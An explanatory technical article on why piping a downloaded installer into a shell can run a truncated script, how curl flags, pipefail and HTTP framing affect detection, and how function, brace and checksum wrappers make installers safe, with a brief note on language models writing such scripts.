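# Piping remote installers into a shell, and why scripts written by language models lack the safeguards

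## What happens when a downloaded script is piped into a shell

Many projects that make software for Linux and macOS give their users a single line to paste into a terminal:

```
curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash
```

Pipe installation downloads an installer, a shell script that a project publishes to install its software, and feeds it directly to a shell, the program that runs such scripts. This is quick and usually works, but the shell starts running the script before all of it has arrived. If the connection drops, the shell may already have run part of the script without receiving the rest. A few extra lines in the script prevent this. Language models now write a lot of shell code, and it is not obvious that they add those lines when nobody has mentioned the danger.

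### Shells, scripts and pipes

A shell reads commands as text and carries them out, mostly by starting other programs. When someone types `mkdir photos` into a terminal, the shell starts the program `mkdir`, which makes a directory called `photos`. Bash, from the GNU project, is the usual shell on Linux. It largely follows POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, which describes a plainer shell called `sh`. A script is a text file of shell commands, which can include variables, conditions and loops.

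Programs on these systems normally start with three channels open. Standard input brings text in, standard output carries results out, and standard error carries error messages. In a terminal, standard input comes from the keyboard and the other two go to the screen. The vertical bar in the one-liner is a pipe. Under the POSIX specification from The Open Group (2024), the shell connects the standard output of the command on the left to the standard input of the command on the right. Standard error still goes to the screen.

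The program on the left of the pipe, curl, fetches data from web addresses. By default it writes that data to standard output rather than to a file, as a Baeldung tutorial points out, so the installer's text can pass into the pipe without touching the disk. On the right, the user's shell starts a new copy of Bash without giving it a file name. According to *Invoking Bash*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, Bash reads commands from standard input when no arguments remain after its options, so it treats whatever comes through the pipe as commands.

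### What the flags do

curl accepts single-letter options in a bunch behind one minus sign, according to curl's *Command line options*, so `-fsSL` is four separate switches.

`-L` makes curl follow redirects. Projects often advertise a short address that redirects to the file's real location, and without `-L` curl would stop at the redirect.

During a transfer, curl shows a progress meter, and if the transfer fails, it prints a one-line error message. `-s` silences both, and adding `-S` restores the error message while leaving the meter off. *curl ootw* (2020), a post on the blog of curl's author, dates the later addition of `-S` to May 1999, when curl was fourteen months old. It was for people who wanted quiet but still wanted to know about failures.

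The `-f` option handles error responses from web servers. A server that cannot find a file sends a status code, such as 404, along with a page explaining the problem. By default, curl does not count this as a failure and passes the page to Bash, which tries to run it. If the page reads "404: Not Found", Bash looks for a program named "404:". With `-f`, according to curl's *--fail* page, curl outputs nothing from a response whose code is 400 or higher and exits with error 22. The same page warns that the option is not fail-safe, and that responses with codes 401 and 407, which concern authentication, sometimes get through. *Invocation Styles*, a catalogue of installer commands, lists Docker and Claude Code with `-fsSL`, but Laravel and the Google Cloud SDK with `-sL`, which lets error pages through and also hides curl's own error messages.

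None of the four switches protects against a connection that drops partway through the download. The server sends the status code before the script, so a download can begin with a success code and still break off at line 40. curl then reports an error, but it cannot take back what it has already written to the pipe.

The error may also go unnoticed by anyone who relies on exit statuses, the numbers by which programs report success (zero) or failure (anything else). GNU's *Pipelines* explains that a pipeline takes the exit status of its last command, here Bash, unless the user has turned on the `pipefail` option. If the address is wrong and `-f` works as intended, curl exits with 22 and sends nothing, so Bash receives an empty script. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *sh(1p)*, a shell whose input holds no commands exits with zero. The whole line therefore counts as a success, although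 it has installed nothing. A person at the keyboard can still see curl's error message because of `-S`, but an automated build that checks only the exit status will not detect the failure.

### Two programs at the same time

When a one-liner pipes curl into bash, bash can start running the script before curl finishes downloading it. The shell starts all the commands in a pipeline together, each as a separate process. curl receives data from the network in chunks and writes them out as they arrive. Bash reads from the other end of the pipe, and when it runs out of text it waits for more.

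The download can run ahead of Bash because the pipe stores text that Bash has not yet read. On Linux, a pipe holds 64 kilobytes by default, which is more than many installers contain. On a fast connection, the complete script may be in the pipe while Bash is still running the first few lines. On a slow or failing connection, Bash runs each piece more or less as it arrives.

Bash starts running a piped script without first reading all of it, even when the full text is already in the pipe. Programs that a script starts normally share the shell's standard input, and POSIX forbids the shell to read ahead and consume text meant for one of those programs. Bash complies by reading a pipe one byte at a time. If an installer uses a `read` command to get a yes or no from the user, that command takes the next line of the script as its answer, because standard input now contains the script. According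 to *Invocation Styles*, the Google Cloud SDK's installer avoids this problem by reading from `/dev/tty`, the terminal itself.

### One complete command after another

*Shell Operation*, a section of GNU's Bash manual, lists the steps the shell follows. Bash reads some input, splits it into words and operators, parses these into commands, fills in variables and the like, sets up any redirections, executes the command and usually waits for it to finish. It then reads more input. If a script is still arriving, it matters how much Bash has to read before it can execute a command.

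POSIX requires a shell to execute each "complete command" it recognises before it starts to parse the next. *Aliases*, a page in GNU's Bash manual, gives the same rule. Bash always reads at least one full line, and "all lines that make up a compound command", before it executes any of what it has read.

A simple command is a program's name with its arguments, such as `mkdir bin`, and the shell can run it when the line ends. A compound command begins with an opening word or symbol and ends with a matching closing one. The shell can't interpret the whole command until it reads the closing word or symbol, so it runs none of the contents before then.

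| What the script contains | How far the shell must read | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| A simple command, `mkdir bin` | To the end of the line | The command runs |
| Two commands on one line, `cd bin; ls` | To the end of the line | Both run, in order |
| A line that ends in `&&` | To the end of the command that continues it | The first command runs, then the second if the first succeeded |
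| A condition, `if` | To `fi` | The shell tests the condition and runs the matching branch |
| A loop, `for` or `while` | To `done` | The loop runs |
| A brace group, `{` | To `}` | The contents run, in order |
| A function definition, `setup() {` | To `}` | The shell stores the function and runs none of its contents |

Before running a compound command such as `if`, the shell reads to the end of the line containing the closing word, because a redirection that sends the command's output to a file may follow that word. When one compound command is inside another, the shell runs neither until it has read the whole outer command, so an `if` inside a brace group waits for the closing brace.

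Functions are different because the shell doesn't run their contents as it reads them. A function is a group of commands under a single name. Defining one is itself a command, which the shell carries out by storing the contents. GNU's *Shell Functions* says that the contents execute whenever the function's name is used as a command. They therefore run only after the shell has read the whole definition and a later line that calls the function.

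Commands outside any function or other enclosing block are global-scope code, which the shell runs as soon as it has read them. Many short scripts contain nothing else. The Bash manual uses "global" a little more widely, for any point at which the shell is not executing a function, so it also covers a top-level `if` block, even though the shell doesn't run the block's contents until it has read `fi`.

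Anyone with a terminal can see the rule in effect. In the command below, the part in parentheses simulates a very slow curl by sending a three-line script, `echo one`, `echo two` and `echo three`, with five seconds between the lines. The `echo` command prints its arguments.

```
(echo 'echo one'; sleep 5; echo 'echo two'; sleep 5; echo 'echo three') | bash
```

Bash prints "one" at once, "two" after five seconds and "three" after ten. At the seventh second it has executed two thirds of the script, and it has no information about the remaining third, not even that there is one. Now put braces around the same three commands:

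```
(echo '{ echo one'; sleep 5; echo 'echo two'; sleep 5; echo 'echo three; }') | bash
```

Nothing appears for ten seconds, and then all three words appear together. If the opening `{` becomes `f() {`, nothing ever appears, because the script defines a function `f` but does not call it. Adding a fourth line containing only `f` would print the three words.

### Why shells do not read the whole script first

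Many languages, including Python, parse a whole file before running any of it, so a missing bracket on the last line stops the first line from running. A shell detects such a mistake only after running everything above it.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that people also type commands into shells. kre (2024) pointed out on the Bash mailing list that shells interpret input in much the same way wherever it comes from, and asked whether anyone would want a login shell that collected commands all day and executed none of them until logout. For a long time this behaviour was customary but not a written rule. In June 2016 Hansen, in *unspecified how much is parsed before execution begins*, reported the omission to the maintainers of POSIX. The sentence about complete commands came out of that report, with a list of advantages to justify it. A script can check whether the shell supports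 an unusual feature before reaching the lines that use it. An author can append a compressed archive to a script that unpacks it, since the script can exit before the shell tries to parse the archive as commands. The shell also needs less memory if it does not have to hold the whole of an extremely long script.

These are good reasons when a shell reads files from a disk or commands from a keyboard. They were not about network connections, but the shell behaves the same way when the one-liner pipes a download into it.

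Projects accept this because the alternatives take more work. Linux distributions use different package formats and release on their own schedules, so a project that wants to reach everybody has to prepare several packages and wait for other people to accept them. A script can detect the system and processor and download the right files. Its author can change it at any time, and the instructions fit on one line.

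### Models, agents and the two kinds of request

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from very large amounts of existing text. Much of that text is code, and developers train the models further to follow instructions, so a model can write an install script on request. A model on its own outputs only text, so someone else has to save the script and run it. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands through tools. The software around the model carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to it. An agent can therefore write an installer and can also run one written by someone else. Claude Code, which users can install with the one-liner above, is a coding agent.

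A model can be asked to write an installer or to review an existing one. A script made entirely of global-scope code satisfies a request such as "make an install script for my program" whenever the download completes, which is nearly always. Testing on the developer's own machine will not reveal what happens when a download is cut off, because the file on the disk is complete. In a review, the model's task is to find faults, but requests for review differ in how much help they give. "What happens if the connection drops while this is running?" nearly gives away the answer, whereas "review this script" leaves the model to find the problem.

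A model guards against a hazard unprompted if it does so when the user hasn't mentioned the hazard, security or review. The generation-review gap is the difference between the faults a model can point out in review and those it avoids when writing. Because of this gap, a model that correctly explains why a shell might run only half of an installer may still write an installer that is unsafe to pipe. To measure the gap, a researcher has to ask the model both to write a script and to review one, with the same hazard at issue in each.

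## Working out what a cut-off installer will do

What a truncated installer does depends mostly on where the download stopped. The script below consists entirely of global-scope code and upgrades a program called `tool` in `/opt`, where Linux systems often keep add-on software. An earlier step has saved the new version as an archive in `/tmp`.

```
mkdir -p /opt/tool-new
tar -xzf /tmp/tool.tar.gz -C /opt/tool-new
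mv /opt/tool /opt/tool-old
mv /opt/tool-new /opt/tool
rm -rf /opt/tool-old
```

The first two lines make a directory and unpack the archive into it. The `mv` commands move the old version aside and put the new one in its place, and the last line deletes the old version. Normally only root, the administrator's account, can write to `/opt`, so a user would pipe this script into `sudo bash`.

### Where the cut falls

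If the download stops between two commands, the commands that arrived run as the author intended and the rest never run. A cut after the second line leaves an unused directory and a working old version. A cut after the third line leaves nothing at `/opt/tool`, although both versions are still on the disk under other names.

Running the installer again often repairs a half-finished installation. Here, the second run fails to move `/opt/tool`, because nothing is there, and the next line puts the new version in place. But many installers start with `set -e`, which makes the shell stop at the first command that fails. With that setting, every later run stops at the same `mv` until somebody fixes the directories by hand.

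If the cut falls inside a command, the shell receives a shorter command, which may still be valid but do something different. For example, if the third line is cut off after the `o` in the second `/opt`, Bash runs `mv /opt/tool /o`, and the program ends up in `/o`.

Authors often split a long command over several lines by ending each line with a backslash, but this doesn't protect against a cut-off download. Under The Open Group's rules, the shell removes the backslash and the newline after it, so the first half can still run as a command on its own. If the author had split the `tar` line before `-C /opt/tool-new` and only the first half arrived, `tar` would unpack the archive into the user's current directory.

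*Hold a Healthy Sense of Caution Whenever Running a curl|bash Command* gives a worse example, which MacArthur admits is contrived. A server sends `chmod -R 777 /specific/directory` in pieces and fails just after the first slash, so the user's shell runs `chmod -R 777 /`. If root runs this, every account on the machine gets permission to read, change and execute every file.

A cut inside a quoted string or a compound command usually causes a syntax error. Bash reaches the end of its input before finding the closing quotation mark, `fi`, `done` or `}`, so it prints an error and exits without running the unfinished part. Everything above that part has already run.

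Here-documents are an exception. A here-document is text in a script that the shell passes to a command as input, and it ends at a marker line such as `EOF`. Installers often use one to write a configuration file. If the script is cut off before the marker, Bash prints a warning but still runs the command with the text it has, leaving the configuration file incomplete. Bash reports a syntax error only if the here-document is inside a compound command whose end is also missing.

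### Why an unfinished last line still runs

Bash normally waits for the end of a line before running anything on it, but the end of the input also ends the line, so a line cut off before its newline can still run. Under the first of The Open Group's token rules, a shell that reaches the end of its input treats the word it was reading as finished. The same behavior lets Bash run `bash -c 'echo hello'`, which contains no newline, and the last line of the many script files that lack a final newline.

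Nor can Bash tell a broken download from a complete one. When curl exits, for whatever reason, its end of the pipe closes, and Bash sees an ordinary end of file. The `printf` command below sends one full line and part of another:

```
printf 'echo one\necho tw' | bash
```

Bash prints "one" and then "tw".

### One command, byte by byte

The last line of the example, `rm -rf /opt/tool-old`, has 20 characters. If the script is cut off after the twentieth, the command is complete and works as intended. The table covers all 19 shorter beginnings, assuming that root is running the script with GNU `rm`, that `/opt/tool` holds the version just installed, and that nothing on the machine has one of the shortened names.

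| Characters received | Last piece to arrive | What happens | Bash's exit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `r` | Bash finds no program of that name | 127 |
| 2, 3 | `rm`, with or without a space | `rm` prints an error because it has no file to remove | 1 |
| 4 | `rm -` | `rm` looks for a file named `-` and prints an error | 1 |
| 5 | `rm -r` | `rm` prints an error because it has no file to remove | 1 |
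| 6, 7 | `rm -rf`, with or without a space | Nothing | 0 |
| 8 | `/` | `rm` refuses | 1 |
| 9, 10 | `/o`, `/op` | Nothing | 0 |
| 11, 12 | `/opt`, `/opt/` | `rm` deletes `/opt` and everything in it | 0 |
| 13 to 15 | `/opt/t`, `/opt/to`, `/opt/too` | Nothing | 0 |
| 16 | `/opt/tool` | `rm` deletes the new version and leaves the old one | 0 |
| 17 to 19 | `/opt/tool-`, `/opt/tool-o`, `/opt/tool-ol` | Nothing | 0 |

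Three of the 19 beginnings delete something the user wanted. Ten do nothing and print nothing, because of the `-f` option. According to GNU's *rm* page, `-f` makes the program ignore files that do not exist and the absence of any file name.

GNU `rm` has a safeguard for a cut at the eighth character, which looks the most dangerous. The program will not operate on the root directory unless the user adds `--no-preserve-root`, according to GNU's *Treating / specially*. The developers' test, Debian's *r-root.sh*, checks for the message "it is dangerous to operate recursively on '/'" and intercepts the system call that deletes files in case the safeguard fails. `chmod`, `chown` and `chgrp` have no such safeguard by default, so MacArthur's `chmod -R 777 /` would run. GNU calls these three programs arguably more dangerous than `rm` on the root directory, since they often work much faster and damage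 more files before anyone can interrupt them.

An installer can do this kind of damage without root. `rm -rf ~/.tool` deletes a hidden directory in the user's home directory (`~`). If the line stops after `~` or `~/`, the command deletes everything the user keeps in the home directory. If it stops after `~/.`, the command deletes nothing, because `rm` rejects any path whose last part is a single dot.

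The placement of quotation marks affects what a cut-off `rm` command deletes. In `rm -rf "/opt/tool-old"`, a cut anywhere in the path leaves a quotation mark open, so Bash reports a syntax error and deletes nothing. In `rm -rf "$PREFIX"/tool`, the quotation closes before the path is complete, so a cut just after the second mark deletes the directory in `PREFIX`, which might be `/usr/local`.

Cuts do not fall evenly across an installer. If they did, about one truncation in 2,700 would hit one of the three bad points in an installer of 8,000 characters that contained the line from the table. Over HTTPS, data travels in encrypted records of up to 16 kilobytes, and curl can pass on a record's contents only when it has the whole record. An installer that fits into one record therefore arrives complete or not at all. A longer one can be cut at the record boundaries, which depend on the server.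 But a fault on the server itself can cut the text anywhere.

### Why the failure can pass for success

Suppose the connection drops just after `/opt/tool`. curl prints "transfer closed with outstanding read data remaining" and exits with error 18. Bash runs the shortened `rm`, which succeeds, then reaches the end of its input and exits with zero, the status of the last command it ran. Because the pipeline takes its status from Bash, the line counts as a success, although it has just deleted the program it was installing. The same is true for 13 of the 19 beginnings in the table. A cut inside an `if` block is easier to detect, because the syntax error gives Bash a non-zero status.

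According to GNU, a pipeline run with the `pipefail` option on returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if all succeeded. In the example above, it would return curl's 18. If Bash had also failed, it would return Bash's status, and only the message on the screen would show that the download had failed.

The user has to turn on `pipefail` in the shell that runs the one-liner. Many installers begin with `set -euo pipefail`, but that setting applies only to pipelines inside the installer. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked the maintainers of POSIX to adopt the option, which the ksh93 shell had offered since 1998. The wording they drew up makes the shell use the setting in force when a pipeline starts, so the downloaded script cannot change the setting for the pipeline that delivers it. Some older systems lack the option. Debian's packages of dash, the small shell that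 Debian and Ubuntu install as `sh`, gained it only in May 2024 (Debian, *Accepted dash 0.5.12-7 (source) into unstable*, 2024).

`pipefail` can also report a failure when nothing is wrong. An installer may find that the program is already up to date and exit early. If curl still has text to send, it fails with error 23 because the pipe is closed, but if it has already written the whole script to the pipe, no error occurs. The same command can succeed one day and fail another, depending on the script's length and the connection's speed. In the discussion of Weeks's request, one of the standard's maintainers raised the same problem with `grep` and `head`, since `head` stops reading as soon as it has enough lines.

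Above all, the exit status arrives too late to prevent any damage. In a June 2022 discussion on the news site LWN (marcH and nybble41, 2022, *The malicious "rustdecimal" crate*), marcH remarked that pipelines in general are unsafe without `pipefail`, and nybble41 replied that `curl | bash` is unsafe even with it, because the script runs before the download is complete. An automated build with `pipefail` can stop and report the error, which is useful, but it cannot restore a directory that `rm` has deleted.

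### When curl can detect a short download

`pipefail` helps only if curl exits with an error, which curl can do only if it can tell where the script should have ended. *RFC 9112*, the HTTP/1.1 standard, defines several ways for servers to mark the end of a response.

The simplest way to detect a cut-off response is a `Content-Length` header, which states the number of bytes to expect. If the connection closes before that many have arrived, the standard requires the recipient to treat the response as incomplete. A server that generates a page while sending it may not know the length, so it can instead send the text in chunks, each preceded by its size, and finish with a chunk of size zero. If the final chunk is missing, the response is incomplete. curl uses error 18 for a wrong length, and its author, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed in *Conditions for CURLE_PARTIAL_FILE (18)* (2013) that the error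 also covers a broken last chunk. HTTP/2 marks the last piece of each response with a flag, and curl's *Exit code* page lists errors 16 and 92 for HTTP/2 faults. Error 56 covers lower-level failures in receiving network data.

A server may also send neither a length nor chunks and close the connection when it has finished. RFC Editor states that the recipient then cannot tell a complete response from one interrupted by a network failure, and keeps the method mainly for compatibility with older software. Over HTTPS, the two sides are supposed to exchange a closing message before they disconnect, and the standard counts the response as incomplete if that message is missing. Plain HTTP has no such message, so curl exits with zero after an interrupted download and even `pipefail` reports success.

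None of these checks catches MacArthur's broken server. The program on the server hits an error halfway through writing the script, leaves its loop and closes the response normally. Under the protocol, the response is complete, so curl reports no error.

Sometimes the connection stays open but delivers no data. curl returns error 28 when a time limit runs out, but by default it sets no limit on the transfer as a whole. It may therefore wait a long time, and Bash waits too, having already run part of the script.

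Error 18 doesn't prove that text is missing, either. It means that the number of bytes received differs from the number the server announced, and servers sometimes announce the wrong number. Stenberg (2021) recalled trying in 2014 to make Firefox reject incomplete responses and mostly giving up after several months. Widely used server software often left out the final chunk, and wrong lengths were still fairly common for compressed pages. As a result, browsers are more lenient than curl. A Mozilla bug report describes a cut-off response that Firefox displayed without an error, while curl reported the missing data. Someone who opens an installer in a browser to read it first may therefore see only part of it and get no warning.

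### Commands that swallow the rest of the script

A script can lose its end even when the download is perfect. A `read` command takes one line of a piped script as its input, but other programs take everything that is left. наб (2022), in *input*, a proposed change to dash, gives a three-line script as an example:

```
id
cat
good!
```

`id` prints the user's identity. `cat`, when given no file name, copies its standard input to the screen until the input ends. `cat` reads the third line before Bash does, so it prints "good!" and Bash never treats that line as a command. If `cat` were near the top of a long installer, it would print the rest of the installer instead of letting Bash run it. Bash would then find no more input and exit, usually with zero. curl would also exit with zero because it delivered every byte, so `pipefail` would not reveal the problem.

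Few authors would write a bare `cat` by mistake, but less obvious programs do the same. `ssh`, which runs commands on another machine, forwards its standard input there by default. A program that prompts "Continue?" may need only one line, but many programs read a pipe in blocks of several thousand bytes. Bash then resumes where the program stopped reading, which can be the middle of a command. The author will not see this when running the saved file with `bash install.sh`, because standard input is then the keyboard.

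The outcome also depends on the shell. dash 0.5.12 broke the POSIX rule against reading ahead by reading up to 8,192 bytes at a time. In наб's example, it had already read the third line before `cat` started, so it tried to run "good!" as a command. An installer shorter than 8,192 bytes could therefore work with `curl | sh` on Debian but be cut short with `curl | bash`. With a longer installer, a program like `cat` would read everything after the first block. dash would then run the rest of that block and stop where the block ended, possibly halfway through a command, as if the connection had dropped there.

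dash's maintainer adopted a version of the fix in January 2023. Debian's *dash* page still listed a package based on 0.5.12 for the stable release in December 2025, so the older behaviour may persist there unless Debian has added the fix itself.

### When the user's own shell runs the script

When the Bash on the right of a pipe ends, its variables, settings and current directory disappear with it. Some instructions avoid this on purpose, because the installer is meant to change the user's current session, for example by adding a directory to the list where the shell looks for programs. They use `source`, or its short form `.`, which makes the user's own shell run the script:

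```
source <(curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh)
```

Bash collects the whole of a sourced file before it runs any of it, but it still runs an incomplete one.

An `exit` command that would end only the extra process in a pipe installation now closes the user's terminal, or the connection if the user is logged in to a remote machine. Settings changed by the installer also stay in force. If it contains `set -e`, the next command that fails closes the session, even if the user only mistyped a name. In the discussion that Weeks started, a contributor noted that changing some default options breaks Bash's completion of half-typed commands, because the shell functions behind it assume the defaults.

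A careful author may restore the old settings at the end of the script. If the download breaks off before those lines, the user can be left with `set -e` switched on and no message to explain it.

### How often truncation does harm

There appears to be no well-documented case of a truncated installer destroying somebody's files, but warnings about it are easy to find. *The curl* (dstreefkerk, 2026) lists truncated scripts among three points that nearly every article against pipe installation makes. MacArthur's example and the `rm` line above are both invented.

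When people raise the danger with a particular project, they usually describe a possible failure rather than one that has happened. In the forum thread *Why official Rust sites asks to pipe curl to bash?*, a critic objected that a connection error could make the shell run half of the Rust installer. Another user posted the script and asked how a truncated version could cause trouble. The critic conceded that this one could not, but maintained that other scripts were harmful when truncated and that piping installers into a shell was a bad habit. The GitLab issue *edge case parcial execution of installation script* is a request to guard against partial execution, and it reports no incident. It quotes a comment in Docker's installer about "only getting half the file", so Docker's developers thought the risk worth a few lines of code.

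Interrupted downloads are fairly common. Stenberg (2018), in *curl*, answered a user who "frequently" saw error 18, apparently in connection with a proxy. Kostira (2021), in *Corrupted download when using the resume option?!*, described using a loop to fetch a 10-megabyte file over a poor connection, resuming the download whenever it broke. Neither case involved an installer, and a script of a few kilobytes takes far less time to download than a 10-megabyte file.

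The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because most truncations would be hard to recognise. A half-finished installation resembles any other failed installation, and users naturally run the command again, which often works. A user who lost a directory because of a truncated command would find no command to delete that directory in the full installer on the server.

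## Writing an installer that runs only if it arrives whole

A shell runs each command as soon as it has read the whole command, so an installer is safe to pipe if the entire script is a single command, or if nothing before the last line changes the machine. Developers do this by putting the script inside a function, a pair of braces or an `if` block, or by publishing a short script that downloads and checks a longer one.

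### The function wrapper

The upgrade script from the previous section needs only a few extra lines:

```
#!/bin/sh
main() {
  set -eu
  mkdir -p /opt/tool-new
  tar -xzf /tmp/tool.tar.gz -C /opt/tool-new
  mv /opt/tool /opt/tool-old
  mv /opt/tool-new /opt/tool
  rm -rf /opt/tool-old
}
main "$@"
```

Nothing in the body runs until the last line calls the function. On that line, `"$@"` passes any arguments from the user to the function. Users who pipe the installer into bash put these arguments after `bash -s --`, as in `curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | bash -s -- --quiet`.

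| Where the script stops | What happens | Bash's exit status |
|---|---|---|
| In the first line, which is a comment | Nothing | 0 |
| In the word `main` on the second line | Bash finds no program of that name | 127 |
| Between `main(` and the closing brace | Syntax error, and nothing runs | 2 |
| After the closing brace, before the last line | Nothing | 0 |
| After `m`, `ma` or `mai` on the last line | Bash finds no program of that name | 127 |
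| After `main`, with or without the space | The whole body runs, without the user's arguments | That of the body |
| After `main "`, `main "$` or `main "$@` | Syntax error, and nothing runs | 2 |
| Before the final newline | The whole body runs as intended | That of the body |

If the download of a long installer is cut off, it most likely ends inside the body. The shell then usually reports a syntax error, which stops an automated build even without `pipefail`.

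If the script is cut off between the closing brace and the call, however, Bash never runs the function, prints nothing and exits with zero. The machine is unchanged, but an automated build carries on as if it had installed the tool. The gap is usually only a few characters long, but in Docker's installer it is about 115 characters longer than necessary because it contains the comment explaining the wrapper.

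If the download is cut off after `main` on the last line, the script may run without the user's options, so someone who asked for version 1.4 may get the latest version instead. An installer can avoid this by taking options from environment variables. Tailscale, which makes private-network software, ends its installer with just `main`, and users choose a version by writing `TAILSCALE_VERSION=1.88.4` before `sh` on the right of the pipe. That setting is on the user's machine, so a broken download cannot remove it.

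The function's name matters too, because a shortened name may also be a command. If the last line calls `install_tool`, a cut after seven characters leaves `install`, a standard program that copies files. Without arguments, it only prints an error and exits with 1. But `reboot_if_needed` could leave `reboot`, which restarts the machine if root is running the script. `main` is safer because no common program is named `m`, `ma` or `mai`. Docker's `do_install` can leave `do`, a shell keyword, so Bash reports a syntax error.

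Windisch's *Wrap installer in a function* moved Docker's existing commands into a function so that they would not start before the download finished. Most of the change was indentation. It also replaced a here-document with separate `echo` commands, probably because the marker that ends a here-document normally must be at the start of its line. Anyone wrapping an old script can easily break it by indenting that marker.

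Tailscale's installer has a comment saying that the function is there "so that a truncated partial download doesn't end up executing half a script". The comment dates from the first version (Tailscale, 2021) and reached a much wider audience on 29 April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog about programming and language models.

Users see the one-line install command but rarely the script it runs, so a project can copy the command without copying how the script is written. The GitLab issue *edge case parcial execution of installation script* concerned a project whose documentation defended pipe installation by pointing to other projects. According to the issue, all of those projects put their scripts in a function, but this one did not.

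### The brace wrapper and the `if` block

A brace wrapper needs no call at the end:

```
#!/bin/sh
{
  set -eu
  mkdir -p /opt/tool-new
  tar -xzf /tmp/tool.tar.gz -C /opt/tool-new
  mv /opt/tool /opt/tool-old
  mv /opt/tool-new /opt/tool
  rm -rf /opt/tool-old
}
```

If this script is cut off in its first line, nothing runs and Bash exits with zero. If it is cut off anywhere between the two braces, even near the end, nothing runs, and Bash prints a syntax error and exits with 2. Once the closing brace has arrived, Bash runs everything with the user's arguments and exits with the status of the last command. nvm, a program that installs versions of Node.js, uses this design.

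The closing brace should be alone on its line. If the author writes `} > install.log` and the download is cut off right after the brace, the script runs without the log. Anything added later below the brace is unprotected. The `local` command, which keeps a variable inside a function, does not work in a plain brace group.

An `if` block does the same job with words instead of braces:

```
#!/bin/sh
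if true; then
  set -eu
  mkdir -p /opt/tool
  tar -xzf /tmp/tool.tar.gz -C /opt/tool
fi
```

As with the braces, if the script is cut off in its first line, Bash runs nothing and exits with status 0. A cut after the `i` of `if` makes Bash look for a program called `i` and exit with status 127 when it finds none. A cut anywhere from the end of `if` to the `f` of `fi` causes a syntax error with status 2, and nothing runs. After `fi`, the whole script runs, and its last command sets the status. The bootstrap script for Asahi Linux, which puts Linux on Apple computers, works this way. Using `if` has no practical advantage over braces. If an author replaces `true` with a real test, such as whether the machine runs Linux, and the test fails, the installer does nothing and reports success.

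Authors can also put a function and its call inside a pair of braces. If the download is cut off anywhere between the braces, the shell hits a syntax error, even if the cut comes after the function or in the middle of `main "$@"`. The function can still use `local`.

### A small first script that checks a second

The user can pipe a short script that downloads the real installer to a file and checks it before running it:

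```
#!/bin/sh
{
  set -eu
  sum=5bb0e5fe...
  dir=$(mktemp -d)
  trap 'rm -rf "$dir"' EXIT
  curl -fsSL -o "$dir/setup.sh" https://example.com/1.4/setup.sh
  echo "$sum  $dir/setup.sh" | sha256sum -c -
  sh "$dir/setup.sh" "$@"
}
```

`mktemp -d` creates an empty directory with an unpredictable name, and the `trap` line deletes it at the end. `sum` holds the second script's SHA-256 hash, which is shortened here. A hash is a number computed from a file's contents, and in practice no two different files share one. `sha256sum -c` computes the downloaded file's hash and compares it with the expected one.

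If the first script is cut off inside the braces, the shell runs nothing and exits with status 2. If the connection drops during the second download, curl exits with 18, and `set -e` ends the script with the same status. If a faulty server sends half the file without causing a curl error, the hash doesn't match, so `sha256sum` exits with 1 and the script stops. Otherwise, a shell runs the second script, and the whole installation exits with that script's status.

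Truncation removes the end of a script, so it cannot remove the check and leave the command that follows it. The first script would therefore be fairly safe even without braces. But if the last line stopped after `sh`, Bash would start a new shell with nothing to read, and that shell would exit with status zero. With the braces, the same cut causes a visible failure.

This design makes more work for the publisher, who must put a new hash in the first script for every release. If a server's cache still holds the old first script after the second has changed, the check fails and the user can't install. Including a version number in the second script's address avoids this.

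The second file can also be a program. rustup (2026), the installer for the Rust programming language, detects the user's system, downloads a program to a temporary directory and runs it. It does not check the program's hash, but it makes curl use HTTPS with a recent version of the encryption protocol where curl supports this, and it stops if curl fails. The installer for uv, a Python package manager from Astral, contains a SHA-256 hash for each of 18 archives. If the machine has no `sha256sum`, the installer prints a message and continues without checking, whereas the short script above would stop with status 127.

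### What a wrapper does not cover

Commands above a function wrapper run as soon as they arrive. Settings such as `VERSION=1.4` are harmless there, but a command that deletes the old version is not. Defining functions also doesn't help if the work happens outside them. The installer for the Genkit command-line tool defines several functions but calls them from top-level code. One call reports the run to an analytics service before the script has checked whether it supports the machine.

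Some lines have to stay outside the wrapper function. Certain shells have no `local` command, so rustup tests for it near the top of the script and, if it is missing, makes `local` an alias for `typeset`. A shell replaces aliases when it reads a function, not when it runs the function, so a test inside the same wrapper as the functions that use `local` would run too late to affect them.

A wrapper also doesn't protect against incomplete downloads of files that the script itself fetches. On Debian and Ubuntu, Tailscale's installer fetches a signing key and a package list by piping curl into `tee`, which writes them to disk. The script uses `set -eu` but not `pipefail`, so if curl fails partway, `tee` still succeeds and the script continues with an incomplete file. If that file is the key, the package manager would probably reject the repository, and the installation would stop with a confusing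 error. Docker's installer saves its key with `curl -o`, so a failed download stops the script immediately.

Once the body starts, it can still fail halfway, for example if the disk fills up or the user presses Ctrl-C. In the upgrade script, a failure between the two `mv` commands leaves nothing at `/opt/tool`, just as a truncated download did without the wrapper.

A wrapper makes it likely that the script is complete, but it doesn't show that the script is genuine. Someone who takes over the server can change the commands inside the wrapper, along with any hash the same server supplies. Signatures address this kind of tampering.

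### Adding safeguards for a failure during the run

The script below installs a single-file program. It combines a function with braces and adds some protection for the run itself.

```
#!/bin/sh
{
main() {
  set -eu
  dir=$(mktemp -d /usr/local/bin/.tool.XXXXXX)
  trap 'rm -rf "$dir"' EXIT
  trap 'exit 130' INT
  curl -fsSL -o "$dir/tool" https://example.com/tool-1.4
  chmod 755 "$dir/tool"
  "$dir/tool" --version
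  mv -f "$dir/tool" /usr/local/bin/tool
}
main "$@"
}
```

The earlier upgrade script shows most clearly why `set -e` is useful. Without it, if `tar` failed on a damaged archive, the script could carry on, put the half-unpacked version in place and delete the working one. `set -u` stops the script if it uses an unset variable. Without it, `rm -rf "$PREFIX/tool"` would become `rm -rf /tool` if `PREFIX` were unset.

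`set -e` has exceptions that are easy to trigger by accident. Shells ignore it in any command to the left of `||`, including everything inside a function called there. Both rustup and Astral's installer call their main function with `|| exit 1` after it, so an author who copies that line and adds `set -e` to the function gets no protection from it. Instead of relying on `set -e`, the two installers run important commands through a small function called `ensure`, which exits if the command fails. But when `ensure` runs inside `$( )`, it ends only the extra process that the shell starts there, so rustup checks the result again and exits explicitly.

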